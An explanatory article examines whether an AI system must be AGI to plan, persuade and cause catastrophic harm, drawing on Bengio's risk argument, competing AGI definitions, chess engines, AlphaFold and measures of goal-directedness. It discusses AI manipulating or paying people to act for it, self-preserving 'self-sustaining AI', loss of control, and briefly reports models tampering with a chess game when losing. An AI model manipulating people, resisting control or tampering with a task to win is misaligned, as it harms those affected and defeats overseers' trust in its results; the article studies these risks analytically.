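# Whether an AI system with goals must be AGI to plan, persuade and cause harm

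## The claim, its premises and the meaning of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe imagine an AGI that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and that they can no longer stop. But AI systems can surpass humans at single skills without being AGI. Chess programs that cannot hold a conversation have long beaten every human player, and other programs predict the shapes of proteins better than the best scientists. Perhaps planning and persuasion can also pass the human level before other skills do. A system with a goal and those two skills might then do great damage while failing at things most adults find easy. This possibility is a reason to doubt the common reply that the worry can wait because no AGI exists yet.

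A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do competently. A narrow system, such as a chess program, is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A broad system, such as a large chatbot, handles many kinds of task but has marked gaps, so people deny or dispute that it is AGI. A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is best understood as choosing actions to bring about some outcome.

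### What the defenders claim

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio states the claim carefully in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). He calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would also threaten humanity once it had goals whose execution could be catastrophic. The skills that would make it superdangerous include strategic reasoning, persuasion and manipulation, research on new technologies, and hacking. Bengio writes that such an AI need not be completely general or better than people at every task, though greater intelligence over more domains raises the risk.

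Because Bengio's claim refers to a vast array of tasks, it concerns broad systems rather than narrow ones such as chess programs. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, he says the AI systems of 2023, which he regarded as neither superhuman nor general-purpose, were already safe, though not always fair or accurate.

In his main mechanism, an AI gets people to act for it. An AI that had mastered language but not robotics could get things done in the physical world by paying someone or forming a manipulative emotional bond with them. Organised crime would probably carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that the client was an AI. He adds that a virus, the least intelligent entity there is, could destroy humanity. A virus kills by copying itself inside bodies, with no plan, so this example shows that destruction does not require intelligence. It does not show whether a goal and a partial set of mental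 skills would be enough for a program that has to work through people, who can notice and respond.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, later published *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, which makes the same claim in its headline but supports it with mostly different cases. It says an ill-intentioned expert could develop a new bioweapon with a model that is strong only in biology, attackers could run damaging cyber operations at scale, and non-experts could get help with a dirty bomb. The article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. But it concedes that loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, does depend on AGI. Bengio does not concede this, so his claim differs from the article's.

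### Four premises

The argument in its full form, the one that ends with a machine doing harm in pursuit of its own goal, needs four premises:

1. Superhuman skill can exist without generality.
2. A system can pursue a goal without generality.
3. A system can be skilled at planning and persuasion without full generality.
4. A goal-pursuing system with those skills could cause large harm.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, and it makes premise 3 look plausible by analogy. A critic should question that analogy. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, but persuading a mayor or planning around a police force requires knowing about a great many things. Any system that could do this well might already be general.

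To support premise 2, Bengio points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. He says most systems trained this way already have goals, which their designers specify through the reward. He also thinks a goal is easy to add to a system. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program, turned a chatbot that only answered questions into a system that took steps towards an objective.

The argument has a gap even if all four premises are true. Each of the first three is about something a system can do without being general, but it does not follow that one system could do all of these things without being general. A chess program plans and a chatbot persuades, but a system that did both and kept a goal for weeks might have to be AGI. A single system that does several of these things without being AGI is therefore better evidence than any number of systems that each do only one.

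### Three conclusions that people run together

"It doesn't have to be AGI" can mean that a narrow system could cause great harm by pursuing a goal itself. This narrow-system conclusion requires a very strong form of premise 3, that planning and persuasion among people belong to a small family of tasks that a specialized system could master. Bengio defends the more modest broad-system conclusion, that a system competent at many things, but with gaps that keep it from being AGI, could do such harm. The tool conclusion, which covers most of Transformer's cases, is that people could do the harm with a capable system that has no goals.

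The tool conclusion is a separate claim rather than a weaker version of the other two, because it drops premise 2 and replaces the machine's goal with a person's. When a model correctly answers a bioterrorist's questions, the terrorist, not the model, has the goal and makes the plan. Proof that such models are dangerous would therefore refute the view that only AGI can be dangerous, but not the view that only AGI could escape human control. The remedies also differ, since keeping a tool away from malicious users doesn't stop a system from misbehaving when well-intentioned users run it.

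Bengio's FAQ contains a small calculation that keeps the two routes apart. He asks experts for four probabilities:

- P<sub>A</sub>: within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- P<sub>B</sub>: given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to achieve something catastrophic.
- P<sub>C</sub>: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation.
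- P<sub>D</sub>: given A and either B or C, existing defences protect us anyway.

The risk is then roughly

P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Take invented values of 0.5 for P<sub>B</sub> and 0.2 for P<sub>C</sub>: the bracket comes to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A reader who is certain that no machine will ever develop a dangerous goal sets P<sub>C</sub> to zero, and the bracket falls only to 0.5. Most of the risk survives, and all of what survives is misuse, harm in which a person supplies the harmful goal and the AI system supplies the ability. (The formula has one crude feature. A single P<sub>D</sub> covers both routes, although defences that stop a criminal might not stop a misaligned system, or the reverse.)

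Some cases of misuse also bear on premises 3 and 4. Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, a 2023 joke in which somebody instructed a program to destroy humanity. This counts as misuse because the goal came from a person, but the program was meant to pursue it by itself, and how dangerous it was depended on how well it could plan.

### How much harm

Premise 4 is about large harm, and the argument changes a good deal depending on how much harm is meant. Harm is local if it affects only particular people or organisations, as when a database is wiped, a pensioner is swindled or even someone dies. It is large if it causes many deaths or vast losses. It is catastrophic if it is civilisation-wide or irreversible.

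Bengio's use of "catastrophic" fits this scale, since he includes outcomes in which human rights and democracy suffer severely as well as those in which a large fraction of humans die. He also calls humanity's survival a low bar, because many technologies have done widespread damage that justified prevention without ending the species. Transformer mentions several suicides in which the flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, may have played a significant role. These deaths are grave but local on this scale. To count as evidence for large harm, they need a further argument that the same thing could happen to very many people at once, and getting from there to catastrophe takes another argument.

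### Two definitions of AGI

Whether a dangerous system would have to be AGI depends on what AGI means, and people have never agreed on a definition. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in an article on military technologies, to describe systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act largely on their own and do most work of economic value better than people can. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models were already AGI.

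In *Position*, a paper on "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed these and other definitions and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The rows rank performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better) through "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th) and "exceptional" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than every human). A general system's rating is the level it reaches or exceeds on most cognitive tasks, so it may do far better than its rating on some of them.

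The table's narrow column lists Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as exceptional. It lists the chess program Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman. The general column has entries only at the emerging level. These are the chatbots of 2023, which were competent at short essays and simple coding but no better than emerging at most other tasks. The contrast between the columns illustrates premise 1. According to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update of the paper still placed the field at emerging rather than competent AGI.

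The grid does not specify which tasks count, or how many of them a system must pass. It also has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Much of the argument about danger short of AGI concerns systems that fall between narrow and general.

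Morris and colleagues' view of the danger favours the tool conclusion. They expected the risks from all narrow AI, and from general AI below the expert level, to stem more from human actions. They placed most of the extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators to reach a badly specified goal, at the exceptional and superhuman levels of general AI. This is a judgement without experimental support. The paper also separates ability from autonomy. Greater capability makes more independence possible, but designers and users decide how much a system gets.

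Another approach uses a score to identify AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

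| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The two definitions classify the same systems differently. Morris and colleagues would count a 2023 chatbot as emerging AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 barely a quarter of the way to AGI. Stockfish gets the highest performance rating on Morris and colleagues' grid but would score almost nothing on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten tests, none of which is about chess. A system with full marks on every test except long-term memory storage, where it scored zero, would total 90 and not be AGI.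 Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia that the total hides. On the grid, it might well pass as competent AGI, depending on how strictly one interprets the requirement that a general system be able to learn new skills.

In the scored definition, planning is one of five sub-abilities of on-the-spot reasoning, which together are worth ten points. Another is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, which persuasion presumably draws on. This matters for the question of danger because a system with perfect knowledge, language and reasoning but no other abilities would score 30, so on paper a formidable planner could have less than a third of an AGI's score. But Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another (a theory-of-mind question takes general knowledge as well as reasoning), and the scores don't show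 that such a lopsided system would work. They also list some dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "self-sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. If such AI could arrive before AGI, Transformer conceded too much about loss of control, though the paper only defines this possibility and does not argue for it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of rival definitions, points out that the scored approach leaves out autonomous agency, and that nobody has established whether a test made for humans measures the same property in a machine. Because the approach omits agency, a system's score would not show whether it pursues any goals.

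### Whether the strongest models are AGI

The dispute became public in September 2026. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the "AGI era". Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, noted that this was a claim about how people may one day see the moment, and that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI. But Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists.

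Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the scored definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, criticised Marcus in turn for arguing from a list of ten much harder tasks, some of them closer to superintelligence, after he had helped to write a definition. The criticism has some merit, because sceptics have changed their threshold for AGI about as freely as the companies have.

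The best single piece of evidence on Astra is its result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With the second setup, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its definition of AGI requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are closed worlds with fixed mechanics. Hendrycks and colleagues would agree that the result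 is limited, since they count abstract reasoning of the ARC kind under one of their ten abilities.

By November the argument had shifted from AGI to "superintelligence". On 20 November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no fully self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robot that could match an untrained eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the exchange. LeCun's examples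 are good evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, but weaker evidence against AGI under either definition above, because Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out.

Astra and its successors are best treated as broad systems whose status as AGI is disputed, so damage done by Astra supports the broad-system conclusion only for someone who denies that Astra is AGI. Huang could accept every detail and reply that an AGI did the damage. Damage done by GPT-4 is much clearer evidence, because hardly anyone thinks that a system scoring 27 out of 100 was the AGI people had been warning about.

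## What chess programs and protein-structure predictors show

Chess programs and AlphaFold are the clearest evidence for premise 1, that superhuman skill can exist without generality, because nobody disputes that they fall short of AGI, whereas people disagree about Astra. People who make the argument nearly always start with these two examples. Chess programs support an argument about systems with goals better than AlphaFold does, because they plan and AlphaFold doesn't.

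### Looking ahead on a chessboard

A traditional chess program has two parts, as Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952, and Deep Blue used it to beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

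Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has two replies to each. The program plays out all six sequences on its internal board and evaluates the position at the end of each. The numbers below are invented and measured in pawns, and a positive number means White is ahead.

| White's move | After Black's reply 1 | After Black's reply 2 | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +3.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
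| Knight to the centre | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Pawn forward | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Taking the pawn leads to the best position in the table, but only if Black overlooks the reply that wins the queen. The program assumes that Black will find the best reply, so it scores each move by its worst outcome for White and plays the move with the highest score, which here is the knight move. Programmers call this rule minimax. A deeper search applies the same rule at every level, taking the highest number on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

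The program can also skip checking some replies. Once it has found that the knight move guarantees +0.3, it can reject the pawn move as soon as it finds the reply worth −1.0, because Black's other replies cannot make the pawn move the better choice. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, loses no accuracy and lets the program look much further ahead.

### AlphaZero's way of searching

People supplied most of the judgement in the chess engines of the 2010s. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored positions by adding up expert-designed features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a tuned weight. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned its own judgement. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no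 human games.

AlphaZero's evaluation comes from a neural network. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which amounts to a first guess at where to look, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The program then builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating a short cycle many times before each move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the cycle into four steps:

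1. Selection: start at the current position and follow promising moves through the tree until reaching a position the search has not yet examined.
2. Expansion: add that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: use the network to estimate its value.
4. Backup: carry the estimate back along the path and update the average value of every move on it.

Most of the cleverness is in the selection step. A search that always followed the move with the best average would never discover that a neglected move was better, and one that tried everything equally would waste most of its time. So the program gives each move a score and follows the highest. *OptionZero* (2025) gives the formula for MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, and AlphaZero's rule combines the same ingredients:

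score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network first gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and T is its total number of tries across all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) used 1.25 as the main constant in its experiments with MuZero.

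In a hypothetical position with two moves, the search has tried them 64 times in total, so √T is 8. It has tried move A 49 times, with an average value of 0.30 and a first-guess probability of 0.6. It has tried move B 15 times, with an average value of 0.20 and a first-guess probability of 0.4.

- Move A: 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 8 / 50 = 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42
- Move B: 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 8 / 16 = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45

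The search looks at B next because it has visited B much less than A, even though A has done better so far. If B's average stays at 0.20, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after three more visits the search returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most.

With this method, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, far fewer than Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also suits a neural network, whose estimates are occasionally far off. Minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree, while averaging lets errors cancel out.

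The network learned by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted it so that its values came closer to the actual result and its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices. Training took 44 million games, played in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, and in a 100-game match against it the finished version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

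AlphaZero's algorithm also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. Although the learning method is fairly general, each player it produces is narrow, and the copy that beat Stockfish could not play Go. AlphaZero's success at all three games therefore does not refute premise 1.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The sequence of amino acids fixes the shape, but for half a century nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that introduced the successful version of the program, describes two older approaches. Some researchers tried to simulate the physical forces, which took too much computation even for moderate-sized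 proteins. Others looked for clues in proteins' evolutionary history.

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, relies heavily on the evolutionary clues. Its input is the protein's amino-acid sequence together with the sequences of related proteins, often from other species. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids touching in the folded protein tend to vary together in evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. If a mutation makes one bulkier, for example, a change in its neighbour may restore the fit. A large collection of related sequences therefore contains hints about which parts of the chain touch. Known structures of similar proteins can also serve as starting points.

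The program processes this material in two stages. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, a network called the Evoformer works out the evolutionary and spatial relationships between the amino acids, and a structure module then moves them into place in three dimensions. The program feeds its output back in three times to refine the result. The final output is a set of atomic positions, with a confidence score for each part of the chain. According to AccuraScience's *Limitations of AlphaFold 2 Modeling*, a score above 90 usually means that a region is very reliable, and a score below 50 that it is unreliable or may have no fixed shape.

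The best test of AlphaFold's accuracy is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures without seeing the experimental answers, and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored an average of 0.88 on 96 targets at the 2020 contest, CASP14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* says that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. AlphaFold 2's summed score in the contest was 244, and the best of the 145 other entries scored 92. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were members of the assessment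 team, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

### Why "solved protein folding" is too strong

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure from its sequence, but not the process by which it folds. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, which newspapers and magazines described as AI solving one of biology's biggest problems. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding*, a blog post written after the prize, accepts that AlphaFold solved structure prediction but counts this as only one of at least four folding problems. The others are how a chain gets from its loose state to its folded one, what proteins that never fold are doing, and why some proteins misfold, as they do in Alzheimer's disease.

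Even the claim that AlphaFold solved structure prediction needs qualifying. Many proteins move between several shapes as they work, and AlphaFold 2 normally gives only one. After AlphaFold 3 had changed the program's design, reviewers in 2025 still listed motion and multiple shapes among the open problems. The program's low confidence scores for disordered regions, which have no stable shape, are a useful warning but don't describe what those regions do. According to teaching notes from the University of Virginia's Research Computing group, the CASP14 test used only naturally evolved proteins, so AlphaFold's success there is no evidence about engineered proteins. Nobody had validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations either.

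In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral argues that progress has slowed since AlphaFold 2 because the field depends so much on evolutionary clues. couteiral puts the cost of training AlphaFold 2 at about $80,000 in 2026 prices, which makes a shortage of computing power an unlikely explanation. couteiral also doubts that a shortage of data is the real bottleneck, and notes that Hassabis doesn't think it is. This is one blogger's diagnosis, but it fits the weaknesses above, since engineered proteins have no evolutionary history to supply those clues.

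Despite these limits, AlphaFold shows that superhuman skill doesn't require generality. It is far better than any person at predicting a protein's likely structure from its sequence, and it can do almost nothing else. The limits matter because the argument about dangerous AI uses AlphaFold as a model of what might happen with planning and persuasion, and AlphaFold shows only that a program can outperform everyone at one well-defined part of a hard problem.

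### One of them plans and the other does not

A chess program plans in the strict sense. It chooses a move by working out the consequences in a model, including what an opponent will do to prevent the result it is searching for. If the opponent finds an unexpected defence, the program searches from the new position for another route to the same result. This is a simple form of goal-directed behaviour, so chess programs also give some support to premise 2.

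Stockfish's goal lies entirely on the board. Its model contains pieces and squares but not the computer it runs on or the person at the keyboard, so it could not plan to keep itself switched on, unlike the chess robot in Steve Omohundro's thought experiment.

AlphaFold has no equivalent of winning a chess game. One could describe its refinement of a structure as a search through possible shapes, but these are candidate answers, not actions with consequences. The calculation is the same whether a laboratory uses the prediction to design a drug or deletes it. If somebody used AlphaFold to help make a toxin, the case would support only the tool conclusion. AlphaFold therefore gives less support than it appears to for the argument that "AI already beats us at chess and protein folding, so an AI with a goal could beat us at planning." It shows that prediction can be superhuman without generality,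 but not whether the pursuit of a goal can be.

### From closed problems to open ones

The most serious objection to the analogy is that both programs had unusually favourable problems. Programmers could supply the rules of chess exactly, and a practice game takes a fraction of a second of computing and ends in an indisputable result. Protein structure has no such simulator, but developers had decades of experimental structures in a public database, an enormous supply of gene sequences, and a definite right answer to compare each prediction with.

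Planning a fraud or winning over a mayor has none of these advantages. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), an article about Google DeepMind's game contests for AI models, gives one reason: "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." People also act in ways that no fixed rules cover. It may take months to learn whether a plan worked, and even then it may be unclear why. A failed attempt can also put everyone else on their guard. If each attempt at a fraud took a week, 44 million attempts, one after another, would take about 850,000 years. On this view, AlphaZero's method cannot even start on such tasks, and its success at chess is not a sign of coming success at politics.

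The calculator comparison is too harsh, because programs have already done without several of these advantages. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans inside a model learned from experience, so its search doesn't need the rules in advance. Plaat mentions breakthroughs in poker and StarCraft, where players cannot see everything their opponents have. Meta's program Cicero later negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy. GPT-6 Astra's result on the ARC-AGI-3 games extends the pattern to games without instructions. ARC Prize observed that Astra reduced the unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them and planning its actions.

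AlphaFold may be the best argument that an AI system need not be AGI to plan, persuade and cause harm. It predicts a protein's shape from statistical patterns in the record left by evolution, without simulating the physics of folding, which had seemed necessary but took far too much computation. A system might likewise learn to persuade people from the immense written record of arguments, negotiations and swindles, without the deep understanding of people that persuasion seems to require. People who feel sure that a task needs general intelligence are often picturing how a human would do it.

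But this kind of shortcut is only as good as the recorded data it relies on. AlphaFold has trouble where related sequences are scarce, and a plan for getting past a particular police force would depend on facts about that force which nobody has written down. Predicting a protein's shape also doesn't change it, whereas people who find out about a trick stop falling for it. The games that came after chess all still had fixed mechanics and a definite way to win, so they relax only some of the conditions.

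The two examples therefore leave premise 3 open. They refute the claim that a superhuman skill must come with general intelligence, which was wrong about chess in 1997 and about protein structures in 2020. But they are only weak evidence that planning and persuasion among people can also be separated from general intelligence. The games without instructions are somewhat better evidence, but only about broad systems.

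### How well chatbots play chess

A system with broad abilities can also lack skill at a particular task. Large language models can discuss chess openings, write chess software and explain the rules in dozens of languages, but for years they played the game terribly. Saplin, a developer, started testing them in 2024. In an early experiment, they won no games against an opponent that picked its legal moves at random, and many games reached the 200-move limit.

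In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues repeated the test with more than 50 models, which could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games against the random player and lost 72% by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving invalid moves. Reasoning models won 45% on average, and OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won every game. At low effort, o3 earned an Elo rating of about 758 against a chess engine with adjustable strength, slightly above the average for Chess.com players. Elo is the standard scale for chess strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in every eleven games. Stockfish's rating has passed 3,700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*.

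Those two ratings come from different pools of players, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns against comparing such numbers directly. The same applies to higher ratings from 2026, such as the 1,869 that Doroshenko (2026) lists in *AI Benchmark Digest* for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on another leaderboard. Still, no reasonable adjustment would close a gap this large. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

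Other tests avoid the problem of ratings. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. When Epoch published the test in December, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five fairly strong human players, each given a sample of 20 that was somewhat harder than the full set, solved between 40% and 75%. Specialised programs are strong enough that one of them, Stockfish, supplied the answer key. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 language models played more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

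Part of the weakness seems to be difficulty keeping track of the board. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of legal moves. The report's listed author is a chatbot, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but Kolasani and colleagues also found many invalid moves.

The weakness doesn't come from the basic design of language models. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama model, originally built for text, that reached an estimated rating of 2,630 after training on chess, stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters. Saplin had remarked that models specialised in this way cannot also be good chat models. If he is right, the model lost breadth as it gained chess skill. General models are improving too. In about a year, they went from no wins against a random player to o3 winning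 every game, and all of these results predate GPT-6 Astra. The results show that broad competence didn't automatically bring chess skill, even though the models' training data included far more writing about chess than any grandmaster has read.

A broad system might persuade fluently but plan poorly. If causing harm requires one system to have both skills, that gap protects people only as long as the system cannot get the missing skill elsewhere. A language model that can run software does not have to play chess well, because it can run Stockfish (and some models, when losing to a chess engine, have tampered with the game instead). Specialised programs that anyone may use also exist for predicting protein structures. Nobody has shown a comparable program for planning around a police force, so for now a system would have to be able to do that planning itself.

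## What it means for an AI system to have a goal

Whether a system can pursue a goal without being general (premise 2) depends on what counts as a goal. If a thermostat has a goal because people say it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, the premise is trivially true but has little bearing on danger, since thermostats are harmless. If a goal requires something like human desire, the premise may be false of every existing machine. Most definitions fall between these extremes and differ over whether to judge a system by its behavior or by its internal workings.

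### Behaviour or inner workings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating a system as having a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, people playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot follow its calculations, but if they assume that it is trying to win, they can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

The cognitive account looks at how the system arrives at its actions. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed that a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found this promising but doubted that anyone could say what "represents" means here, since it is unclear what a human brain explicitly represents. He preferred a list of abilities, each a matter of degree:

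- understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- considering many possible plans, including long ones
- choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future
- working towards a single plan rather than several conflicting ones
- changing the plan when circumstances change

The behavioural account of goals is too permissive, because almost any behaviour fits some goal that an observer makes up afterwards. It can also mislead when conditions change. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. An observer of the original levels would have said that its goal was to open chests, and would have predicted its behaviour well until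 the levels changed.

Nobody can reliably identify a goal by inspecting the billions of numbers in a large neural network. Researchers therefore mostly test behaviour, ideally in situations where two candidate goals would lead to different actions.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their method starts with a candidate goal and works out how systems pursuing it would behave at every level of competence. It then takes whichever of these models best predicts the real system's choices, and measures how much better it predicts them than random guessing would. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

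MEG = max<sub>m</sub> E[ Σ ( log₂ m(D) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

D is a choice the system makes, and n is the number of options it has. m(D) is the probability that model m gives to that choice, given what the system can observe. Σ sums over the decisions, E averages over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum picks the best model. The models are called "maximum entropy" because each is as random as possible for an assumed level of success at the goal, which avoids unnecessary assumptions.

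In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right and goes towards it 90% of the time. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of ½, so its average log-probability is log₂ ½ = −1. The best model gives a probability of 0.9 to the mouse going towards the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. The score is the difference, −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits.

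| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

In the bottom row, a mouse that nearly always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that nearly always finds it, because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could put a minus sign on the avoiding mouse's score.

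Scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A chess player who makes 40 moves, with about 30 legal options each time, could score up to 40 × log₂ 30, or nearly 200 bits, while the mouse can score at most one. The difference reflects how much evidence each task provides and doesn't mean that the chess player wants to win 200 times as much as the mouse wants to reach its goal.

The method can also test a class of candidate goals when the real one is unknown, for instance when somebody suspects that a recommendation system is changing its users' preferences but can't say how. This brings back the earlier problem with the behavioural account, because every consistent system gets the highest score if the class includes "doing exactly what it did". A high score is informative only if the class was fairly narrow to begin with.

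### From thermostats to language-model agents

A simple thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above that. We can predict this perfectly by assuming that it aims at 20 degrees, but we can predict it just as well from the rule, which is no harder to state. If somebody opens a window and the room gets cold, the thermostat leaves the heating on while the heat escapes. It considers no plans, so on the cognitive account it has no goal.

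A chess program has a goal on both accounts because it plans how to win. It is strong in several of the abilities Ngo lists but lacks the first, an understanding that it is part of the world.

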